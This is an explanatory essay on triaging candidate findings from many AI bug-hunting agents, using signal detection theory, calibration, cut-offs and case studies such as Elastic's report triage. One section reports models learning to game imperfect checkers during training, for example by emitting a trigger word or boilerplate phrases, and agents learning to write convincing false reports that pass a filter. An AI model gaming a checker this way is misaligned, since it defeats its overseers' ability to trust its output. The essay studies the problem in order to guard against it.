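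How strict a filter should be also depends on the number of attempts. In Iyengar's data on software-repair agents, filtering a single attempt lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter sometimes rejected a correct fix and there was no other attempt to use. A strict filter helped only when there were about four or more attempts.

### Why the top-scored candidates disappoint

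Teams with thousands of candidates often review only those with the highest scores. A score reflects both the candidate's merit and the filter's error, so picking the highest scores selects for both. Suppose merit and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the rest is error. Its score is too high by about 1.1 standard deviations of merit when there are 10 candidates, and by about 2.7 when there are 10,000.

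In this case the top candidate is still the best one to check first, because its expected merit has risen as much as its error. The team only has to remember that its true merit will be lower than its score.

Ranking does harm when the filter has a blind spot that gives certain false candidates very high scores. In the running example of 10,000 candidates, suppose 5% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones get the top score. The top group then contains 25 real candidates and 95 false ones, a precision of 21%. Precision is 32% across all the candidates that pass the filter, so the team would do worse by concentrating on the top group. Adding agents makes this problem harder to avoid because it produces more false candidates. A batch with 19 false candidates has a 17% chance of containing at least one from the blind spot, while a batch with 950 almost certainly contains several.

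Which case applies depends on the filter and the task. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models (models trained to rate answers). On mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On difficult science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites related work in which the quality of the best-scored answer may stop improving with more samples when the generator seldom produces good answers. Before relying on the top scores, a team can check whether they are trustworthy on a small set of candidates with known answers.

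### When agents learn from the filter's verdicts

So far the agents have had no information about the filter. If they see its past verdicts, or if their developers train them to get candidates accepted, they can learn what kinds of candidates pass, including false ones. For example, if the filter is more lenient towards long reports with confident explanations, agents can learn to write those, even without any intent to deceive.

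*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of language models and imperfect checkers, most of which trained a model on the checker's verdicts. The damage depended less on how often the checker was wrong than on whether the model could learn to trigger the error. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, phrases that sound like the start of an argument could fool the judge, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

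Random errors usually did much less harm than consistent ones. When Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, one model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors, although a different model collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed. Some consistent errors were also harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with incomplete programming tests that passed some wrong programs, but these false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps.

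There is still a good argument for giving agents feedback. An agent that never learns why its reports failed will keep making the same mistakes, and reviewers will have to keep catching them. Feedback can also direct agents to more promising code. When Cloudflare confirms that an attacker can reach a flaw in a shared library, it creates new search tasks for the programs that use the library. Among the training studies, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse.

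Feedback can lower f, the number of false candidates per agent, and raise the filter's false-alarm rate at the same time. The number of false candidates that reach people is N × f times the false-alarm rate. With fifty agents, f = 20 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it is 100. If feedback halves f but doubles the false-alarm rate, it is still 100. The agents look better because they produce half as many false candidates, but the reviewers' workload hasn't changed and the remaining false reports are more convincing. Feedback reduces the number of false reports only if f falls by a larger factor than the false-alarm rate rises. The team has to keep measuring both on the agents' current output, because an old test set doesn't include the kinds of false candidates the agents have since learned to get past the filter.

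Giving agents the results of the ground-truth check is safer than giving them the filter's own verdicts, but occasional checks may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, using a fully reliable checker at every tenth training step turned some permanent failures into delays. A reliable check was needed every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. These results come mostly from small models trained on mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for long agent tasks. It is still unknown how quickly a group of bug-hunting agents would learn to exploit its filter.

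## Where should the filter draw the line between misses and false alarms?

A filter that scores candidates needs a cut-off, the score above which a candidate goes to a person. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best cut-off if the team can say how much worse a miss is than a wasted check.

### Two bell curves

Suppose the filter combines all its information about a candidate into one number, the strength of the evidence that the candidate is real. In the simplest version of the theory, this number follows a bell curve centred on zero for false candidates, and one of the same width centred above zero for real ones. Here the "signal" is a real finding, and answering "yes" means passing the candidate to a person.

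The curves overlap, so any cut-off leaves some real candidates below it and some false ones above it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. A team can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

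c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(90%) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. Similarly, z(10%) is −1.28. The running example's filter, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, therefore has a d' of 2.56 and a c of zero. A filter is strict if c is positive and lenient if c is negative.

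Moving the cut-off changes both rates while d' stays the same. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. With a d' of 2.56, the hit rate is 55% at a false-alarm rate of 0.75%, 90% at 10%, and 97% at 26%.

People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (here 96.5%). The area is a fair measure of sensitivity but doesn't help in choosing a cut-off. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, argues that the area averages over many cut-offs nobody would use and leaves out the burden of acting on an alarm.

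### The best cut-off

Take all the candidates with some particular amount of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more common that amount of evidence is among real candidates than among false ones. Multiplying it by the batch's starting odds, b / (1 − b), gives the odds that one of these candidates is real. Passing the candidate risks a false alarm, and discarding it risks a miss. Passing is cheaper on average when the odds that it is real, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So the filter should pass a candidate when

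likelihood ratio > (1 − b) / b × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

The loss from a miss or a false alarm is the difference between the outcome of that error and the outcome of the right decision. For a miss, this is what the team would have gained from the finding, minus the effort it saved by not checking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, shows this explicitly by adding the value of each right decision to the penalty for the matching error.

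The running example has a base rate of 5%, so (1 − b) / b is 19. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the filter should pass candidates with a likelihood ratio above 19 / 10, or 1.9. With two equal bell curves, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is e raised to the power d' × c, so c should be ln(1.9) / 2.56, or 0.25. This is slightly stricter than the present setting and lowers the hit rate from 90% to about 85% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 6.3%. If each false alarm counts as one and each miss as ten, the weighted total of errors falls from 1,450 (50 misses and 950 false alarms) to about 1,350.

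The table gives the best setting of the same filter for four different costs of a miss.

| A miss costs as much as | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Candidates passed | Real findings missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 55% | 0.75% | 348 | 224 | 79% |
| 10 false alarms | 85% | 6.3% | 1,021 | 76 | 42% |
| 19 false alarms | 90% | 10% | 1,400 | 50 | 32% |
| 100 false alarms | 97% | 26% | 2,987 | 13 | 16% |

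A team that leaves the filter at its original setting is therefore acting as if one miss were as bad as 19 false alarms.

The team needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is actually as bad as ten false alarms and the team assumes 19, the total harm from both kinds of error is about 7% higher than it has to be. But if the team assumes 100, the harm is nearly twice what it has to be, and if it assumes one, the harm is about 70% higher.

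Getting the base rate wrong can do as much damage. Suppose the base rate drops to 0.5% and the team keeps the cut-off it chose for 5%. If a miss still counts as ten false alarms, the filter's errors add up to the equivalent of about 700 false alarms, compared with 500 for discarding every candidate. Raising the cut-off to a likelihood ratio of 19.9, the right value for the new base rate, reduces the total to about 300.

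Choosing a good cut-off makes the best use of the filter's existing sensitivity but doesn't increase it. At the 5% base rate, moving the cut-off saved about 100 units. Raising d' from 2.56 to 3 and then choosing the best cut-off would save more than 500.

Teams whose filter produces probabilities can use a simpler form of the same rule. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a system should send a possibly faulty answer to a person exactly when the probability of a fault exceeds the burden of the review divided by the loss the review would prevent. Suppose missing a real finding loses the team the equivalent of 11 checks but saves it one. The net loss from a miss is then ten checks, and the team should review any candidate with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 9% of the candidates scored 0.09 are real.

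### When the number of reviewers sets the line

Many teams never choose a weight for misses, because the number of reports they can check determines the filter's cut-off. Suppose the staff in the example can check 700 candidates instead of 1,400. The filter then has to pass only the 700 with the most evidence. About 384 of those would be real findings and 316 would be false, so the hit rate would fall to 77%.

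The cut-off for this budget is a likelihood ratio of about 4.1, which implies that a miss is as bad as about 4.6 false alarms (19 divided by 4.1). Candidates at the cut-off have an 18% chance of being real. If the managers believe that a real finding is worth ten wasted checks, they should pay for more reviewing, since catching each real finding just below the cut-off would take fewer than ten wasted checks.

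Adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. The first 700 checks turn up 384 real findings, and the next 700 turn up only 66. If the agents produce twice as many candidates at the same base rate and the staff still check 1,400, the filter has to become as strict as it was with 700 checks per 10,000 candidates. A miss then implicitly counts as much as 4.6 false alarms instead of 19, although nobody has decided that real findings matter less.

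Another common approach is to limit the false-alarm rate and catch as much as possible within that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes this as an alternative to stating harms and benefits. Nobody has to decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but the limit implies a ratio anyway. In the running example, capping the false-alarm rate at 1% cuts the hit rate to 59%, which would be right only if a miss were about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

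The paper also warns that a limit on the overall false alarm rate doesn't protect every group. If half of the false candidates come from code in one language and half from code in another, the filter can meet a 1% limit with a rate of 0.1% for the first language and 1.9% for the second. A team that wants a limit for each group needs enough known cases from each to measure its rate.

### Where models put the line on their own

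A model that answers only "pass" or "discard" has a criterion too, even if nobody set it. Researchers have found that some models accept almost everything and others reject most good work, even though the two kinds can have the same sensitivity.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most agents generate more false candidates than real ones, and such a judge would be nearly useless for filtering them. If 5% of 10,000 candidates were real, a judge with a 96% hit rate and a 75% false-alarm rate would pass 480 real findings and 7,125 false ones.

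Gemini 2.5-Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but it also passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. By the formula above, its d' is 1.07. A judge that passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback has a d' of 1.08. Gemini 2.5-Pro therefore seems to have been about as good as that judge at telling valid feedback from invalid, and to look like a much better critic only because it rejected more of both.

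In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pair among models deciding whether to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the cases where they should act and those where they should not. Gemma rarely acted even when it should have, while Phi acted most of the time, often wrongly. The two models needed opposite corrections, which the accuracy figures alone would not show.

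Dong and colleagues measured 44 open models on their own test, which asks whether a given tool would help in a described situation. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. A model's criterion on this test also barely predicted its criterion on three of four other tests. A team therefore has to measure how lenient a model is on the team's own kind of candidates, and measure again after each change of model.

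Other text in the prompt can also move the line. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked an assistant's work in 19 tasks, producing 4,551 usable judgments. The assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, and the recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. The researchers varied how much the assistant wrote about its own checking, from nothing to a long account claiming it had verified every requirement.

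They count rejection as the "positive" answer, the reverse of the convention for a triage filter. Their hits are flawed recommendations that a model rejected, and their false alarms are correct recommendations that it rejected, which a triage team would call misses.

The models rejected 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations whatever the assistant wrote, so a confident account didn't fool them. But some rejected more of the correct recommendations when an account was included. In the worst case, Qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected 58% of them without an account and 96% with the longest one, so its hit rate fell from 42% to 4%. Its stated confidence was just as high when it was wrong, so a team could not have used it to find the errors. Wrong rejections rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

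Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the criterion but not sensitivity, since the pooled d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The change in criterion is clear, but the evidence on sensitivity is weaker than it looks. The formula gives an infinite d' when a model catches every flaw, so the published figure depends on a standard correction. The flaws were also easy to catch, because the model was always shown a customer review that exposed the problem. A long, false bug report may still fool a filter when the evidence against it is hidden in the code.

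Part of the problem was that the reviews in the runs described so far didn't name the restaurant they were about. About 60% of the wrongful rejections included the objection that the review couldn't be matched to the restaurant. Adding the names lowered the 96% to 65%, but false rejections still rose with the length of the account in three of the five models. A team can test for this by running the same candidates through its filter with and without the agent's description of its own work.

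The extra suspicion is a bad tradeoff for triage. When reviews had no names on them, a detailed account cut the share of flawed work accepted across the five models from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of correct work rejected from 39% to 60%. At those rates, a batch with 500 real candidates and 9,500 false ones would produce 133 fewer false alarms and 105 more misses. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

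### Ways to move a model's line

The obvious way to make a model stricter is to tell it to be strict. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models that judged whether 1,099 machine-learning research proposals were methodologically sound. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound and 19.9% of the unsound. The table shows three of the models, with d' and c calculated from the published rates.

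| Model | Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.33 | −1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ordinary | 94.8% | 62.8% | 1.30 | −0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | strict | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | strict | 0% | 0% | – | – |

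The same sentence affected the three models to very different degrees, and GPT-5.4 stopped approving anything. None of them got better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The labels came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers, including the results, and that might have made the models look worse than they were. But 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and under the ordinary prompt the models still approved 64.8% of the ones these researchers considered unsound.

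For the two Claude models, d' fell under the strict prompt. The instruction may have made their judgment worse, or the evidence may not follow two bell curves of equal width, in which case d' changes somewhat as the line moves. Two settings per model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found signs of both problems in three small models answering factual questions. Cautious instructions lowered the two instruction-tuned models' sensitivity and barely changed their criterion. The simple model also assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers is equally spread out, but the spread for wrong answers was only 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for right ones.

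This affects how far a team can trust the arithmetic above. Suppose the example filter has its present rates of 90% and 10% but a spread ratio of 0.6. If the team tightens the cut-off until the false-alarm rate is 6.3%, the hit rate will be 87% instead of the 85% that the simple model predicts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.75%, it will be 72% instead of 55%. The simple model is therefore good enough for small adjustments, but a team planning a large one should measure both rates at several cut-offs.

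Cacioli mainly tested whether temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses words, could control the criterion. Over 168,000 trials, raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion but also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, so the models had not become more knowledgeable. The higher temperature had changed which answers they gave and spread out the probabilities used as evidence. A filter might behave differently because it judges candidates it did not write, but its reasoning would still change with temperature. Either way, a plain cut-off is a better control when one is available.

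A team could also state in the prompt how bad each kind of error is and let the model decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* with four models reviewing 720 code patches, half of which failed their tests. Each model estimated the probability that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. One version of the prompt treated both errors as equally bad. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times worse than rejecting a good one, so the model should reject any patch with at least a 9.1% chance of failing.

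The costs should change a model's decision but not its probability estimate, since the patch is the same in both prompts. But the estimates differed between prompts by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Most of that was ordinary variation, because the models also gave different answers to the same prompt. The remaining difference was 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four models it could have been chance. One model often repeated the 9.1% threshold as its own estimate.

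The effect on decisions was still large. With the 10:1 costs in the prompt, all four models did worse than rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 10:1 rule in ordinary code, the loss fell for every model, by 19% to 69%. But this didn't produce a useful reviewer either, since it at best matched rejecting everything and accepted at most 2.25% of the patches. None of the models could identify good patches reliably enough for 10:1 costs, and no cut-off could have fixed that.

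Still, the comparison supports having the model estimate how likely a candidate is to be real and having code apply the cut-off, so the team can change the cut-off without changing the scores. Similarly, Dong and colleagues could shift a model's criterion by altering its internal activations, with no significant change in sensitivity. But for yes-or-no answers, adding a constant to the model's score for one of the answers worked just as well, and fifty labelled examples were usually enough to choose the constant. Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with one to five for the shift alone, but the gain from training didn't carry over to other tests.

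When several judges vote, the cut-off is the number of votes needed to discard a candidate. Jain and colleagues replaced majority voting with a minority veto, in which four of the 14 judges could reject a piece of feedback. The panel then rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, up from 19.2%, and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. The change is easy to make, but at a 5% base rate this panel would still pass about 6,560 of 9,500 false candidates. Letting any single judge reject feedback wouldn't solve this, because about a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, and shared mistakes like these limit any panel. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find out that four was the right number of votes.

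Error rates are harder to interpret when a filter can answer "uncertain". *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested five models in pipelines where agents propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to refute them. The models often answered "uncertain", and in many conditions they endorsed so few claims that the false discovery rate was undefined. An undefined rate is conventionally counted as zero, which looks like a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, but GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, and 75% of what it accepted was false.

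The rule for weighing misses against false alarms also applies to uncertain candidates. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the team should send these candidates to human reviewers whenever more than one in 11 is real. The team can estimate that fraction by checking a sample.

### The people at the end of the queue

Reviewers apply their own criterion, which shifts when real findings are rare. Wolfe and colleagues discovered this in experiments where people searched images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage and tumours in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it affects even trained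 searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies found the largest effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

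The shift is partly reasonable. The formula for the best cut-off also requires more evidence as the base rate falls, and a careful reviewer should report fewer targets if both errors are equally bad. The shift does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a serious security flaw.

A change of criterion may not be the only reason reviewers miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. The remedy would depend on the cause, since a bored reviewer needs breaks or variety, while an overly strict one needs a reminder of the harm a miss can do. Another possible remedy is to mix in extra cases with a known target, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this worked no better than having two people screen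 each image.

Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some studies without feedback, the shift disappeared, and in tasks where people sorted items into categories, it reversed. An engineer who tries to reproduce each reported bug gets this kind of feedback and mostly learns that the report was false. But reading a bug report differs from glancing at an image, and a reviewer who runs a test has less room for bias than one who relies on an impression.

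If the effect does carry over, a lenient filter will cause reviewers to miss a larger share of the real findings it passes. In the running example, the setting that counts a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms passes 487 real findings in a queue that is 16% real. The setting that counts a miss as being as bad as ten false alarms passes 424 in a queue that is 42% real. If reviewers miss 19% of the real findings in the longer queue and 7% in the shorter one, they will confirm about 395 either way, but the lenient setting will require nearly 2,000 more checks.

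## How is a filter's score calibrated, and how long does the calibration last?

A team that reviews every candidate with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real needs scores it can read as probabilities. Any model will output a number between 0 and 1 when prompted, but candidates scored 0.7 may turn out to be real 30% of the time, or 95%. Calibrating the filter means comparing its scores with checked outcomes and fitting a correction, so that about 70% of candidates with a corrected score of 0.7 are real.

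### Fitting a correction

The labels should come from the team's own pipeline. People check a random sample of candidates drawn before the filter discards any, because everyday work produces labels only for candidates that passed the filter. The checkers shouldn't see the scores, which could sway their judgment.

The team then sorts the sample into groups by score and works out what share of the findings in each group were real. Plotting that share against the group's average score gives a *reliability diagram*. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

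Logistic correction and isotonic regression are two common ways to turn the diagram into a correction. Logistic correction takes the logarithm of the score's odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another, choosing the two numbers that best fit the labels. A few hundred labels can be enough for this, but it can't follow a curve with an unusual shape. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. It starts from the observed shares and, wherever a higher-scored group has a lower share than the group below it, averages the two. This flexibility means it can also fit patterns that are due to chance. In a sample of 400 candidates with 20 real findings, one or two findings can move a step of the curve a long way, so logistic correction is safer there.

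With either method, the team has to redraw the diagram using checked candidates that it left out of the fitting, because a correction nearly always looks good on the data it was fitted to.

Calibration doesn't make a filter better at telling real candidates from false ones. If a team divides a set of calibrated scores by ten, the ranking stays the same, but candidates scored 0.07 are now real 70% of the time. A filter can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing among candidates. In the running example, 5% of the candidates are real, so a filter that gives every candidate a score of 0.05 fits this description.

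### Correcting for a new base rate

Scores are often wrong because the developers calibrated the filter on a test set with a much higher share of real findings than the live stream has. Suppose the filter in the running example was calibrated on equal numbers of real and false candidates, and the evidence follows the two equal bell curves from the previous section. The table compares that test set with the batch of 10,000.

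| Score | Share real in the test set | Candidates in the batch | Real ones among them | Share real in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2.4% | 6,319 | 8 | 0.13% |
| 0.1–0.5 | 26% | 2,281 | 42 | 1.8% |
| 0.5–0.9 | 74% | 914 | 118 | 13% |
| 0.9–0.99 | 96% | 324 | 180 | 56% |
| Above 0.99 | 99.7% | 162 | 152 | 94% |

Passing every candidate that scores above 0.5 again lets through 450 real and 950 false ones, so the filter still separates real from false as well as before. But its scores imply about 1,800 real findings in the batch, when there are only 500.

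If the team knows both base rates, it can repair the scores without fitting anything:

corrected odds = odds of the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

When the base rate drops from 50% to 5%, the odds drop from 1 to 1/19, so the team divides the odds of every score by 19. A score of 0.5 becomes 5%, and a score of 0.9 becomes 32%. The 1 in 11 cut-off then corresponds to an original score of about 0.66.

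The formula assumes that only the mix of real and false candidates has changed, and that each kind still gets the same spread of scores as before. The team can test this by checking a random sample from the new stream, but the high-scoring groups are small. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 32 candidates scored between 0.9 and 0.99, so the share of them that are real would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The team can check extra candidates from these groups, as long as it picks them at random within each group.

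### Estimating the base rate from the filter's verdicts

The correction needs the new base rate, and a team that knows its filter's error rates can estimate it from the share of candidates that pass. That share is b × h + (1 − b) × f, where b is again the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for b gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

base rate = (pass share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

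In the running example, the filter passes 14% of the candidates, so the estimate is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%.

When real findings are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate makes the estimated base rate much less accurate. If the team measured a false-alarm rate of 10% on 300 false candidates, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, and the estimated base rate would then range from 8.4% down to 1.3%. Checking 400 random candidates takes similar effort and, as calculated earlier, gives a narrower range of 3.3% to 7.6%. The formula is more useful for tracking a large stream from week to week once the team has measured the error rates well, provided those rates don't change.

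The estimated base rate can also be impossible. If the filter's true false-alarm rate is 15% and it passes 14% of a batch, the estimate is negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate that incorporates the judge's hit and false-alarm rates. One version lets both rates differ between kinds of output.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

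With prediction-powered inference, the team does not need to know the filter's error rates in advance. It runs the filter on every finding, has people check a small random sample, and uses that sample to measure how far off the filter's verdicts are on average.

Suppose the team checks a random sample of 400 candidates and finds that 20 are real. The filter passed 56 of the 400, made up of 18 real candidates and 38 false ones. That is 36 more than the number of real candidates, an excess of 9% of the sample. In the whole batch, the filter passes 14% of candidates, so subtracting 9% gives an estimate that 5% are real. Because the sample is random, this estimate is right on average however bad the filter is.

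The method's estimate can still be less precise than one that ignores the filter. With these error rates, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the estimate from the labels alone, 20 out of 400. The filter's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. A tuned version of the method gives the filter's contribution a smaller weight, here about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.94 points. It therefore needs about a quarter fewer labels to match the precision of an estimate made without the filter.

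*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives an upper limit on this saving for a judge that marks another model's answers as right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make a random sample of human labels worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times its size. For the filter in the example, ρ² is about 0.25, so 400 labels are worth at most about 535. Running the filter on another million candidates would not raise that limit.

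The main theorem covers a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so even the best method needs at least half as many human labels as would be needed without a judge. In most of the experiments, the savings were below this twofold limit. They exceeded it only when leading models judged much weaker ones or, slightly, when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

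When most candidates are false, the theorem implies that a filter can save at most half of the labels if it is right no more often than a rule that discards every candidate. Suppose 5% of the agents' candidates are real and the filter is right 90% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because the agents are much less reliable than the filter. But swapping the labels "real" and "false" doesn't change the correlation. After the swap, the filter is still right 90% of the time and the "model" is right 95% of the time, so the limit applies.

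Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the evaluated model raises the ceiling on savings from a factor of two to a factor of four. A judge could be that accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it is for some software flaws.

### Why an agreement rate needs the base rate beside it

The example filter agrees with the ground truth on 9,000 of 10,000 candidates, or 90%. A filter that discarded every candidate would agree on 9,500, or 95%. An agreement rate therefore means little unless we also know the rate for a filter with no information.

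Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a post from August 2026, describes a system that triages the security reports sent to Elastic, a search and security software company. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of the year, compared with 600 to 850 in a typical full year. Claude assesses each report in eight stages, including whether a realistic attacker would gain anything new, and a separate review then challenges the result. When feasible, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. A person makes every final decision. Triage costs about $2 for a typical report. On 764 old reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time.

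If the engineers had accepted 15% of those reports, rejecting all 764 would have done equally well, but the share they accepted is missing. On a smaller sample of 300 reports, the system's accuracy rose from 75% to 84% and its precision from 52% to 68% after five rounds of adjustment. Several very different filters could produce those final figures, depending on the share of reports accepted.

| If this share of the sample was valid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
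|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 4% |
| 25% | 68% | 11% |
| 30% | 88% | 18% |

A company that acted on the filters' rejections would miss most of its real vulnerabilities with the first filter and about one in eight with the third. The increase in precision is still good evidence of progress on that sample, because rejecting more findings at random would not have achieved it.

Elastic improved its rules by studying the errors on those same 300 reports, so 84% is not a held-out result. It then ran the system on its full history of 3,317 reports and found problems that the sample had not shown, including too many false positives for injection flaws and too many misses for cross-site scripting, and adjusted the rules again. The 764 reports may overlap with the ones used for these adjustments, and Elastic itself considers performance on new reports the number that matters.

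According to Elastic, the most useful change was telling the system how often engineers had accepted each category of report in the past. These acceptance rates, which give the filter a base rate for each category, range from below 10% to above 50%. They can go out of date. The surge in AI-written reports has probably changed them, and HackerOne's own AI now screens reports before they reach Elastic's system.

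Elastic's internal security team has a similar system for alerts about its own computers. Elastic reports that the system agreed with analysts 60% of the time at first, and 92% after the agents received more context, including how analysts had closed earlier alerts from the same detection rule. Elastic illustrates why that history matters with a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. For such a rule, always answering "false positive" would agree with the analysts 96% of the time.

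The analysts' labels are also not independent of the AI, because analysts see its verdict before they close a case and can close it with a single button marked "AI Correct". The increase may well be real, since analysts who had been ignoring the summaries began to use them, but some of the agreement could come from analysts accepting a plausible verdict. Having analysts close a set of cases without seeing the AI's answer would separate these two effects. Elastic's post on how it decided to let AI close 12% of cases alone also breaks down the system's accuracy by its stated confidence. This breakdown is a reliability diagram in table form, and it is much more useful for such a decision than one overall percentage.

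### A high score with few labels behind it

A ranking can work well without being a calibrated score. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, an agent that looks for bugs in Python modules. A property-based test states a rule that a program should always obey, such as "decoding an encoded file returns the original", and tries it on many generated inputs. The agent reads a module, works out rules from its code and documentation, writes and runs the tests, and reports the failures it considers real bugs. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 reports from 933 modules in 100 packages.

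Claude scored all the reports with a first set of criteria. Two of the researchers then judged 50 reports drawn at random from the top 80%. Of these, 56% were valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The researchers used what they learned to write a second set of criteria, with a maximum of 15 points, and Claude scored all the reports again. Of the 21 reports that got full marks, 18 (86%) were valid and 17 were also worth reporting.

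The second ranking clearly helped. But with only 21 reports at the top score, the true share of valid bugs there could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. The researchers checked only this top group under the new criteria, so nobody knows whether a report with 12 points has an 80% or a 30% chance of being valid. The top group is also too small to include most of the valid bugs. If 56% of the best 80% of reports were valid, those reports contained about 440 valid bugs, and the 18 confirmed at the top score are about 4% of them.

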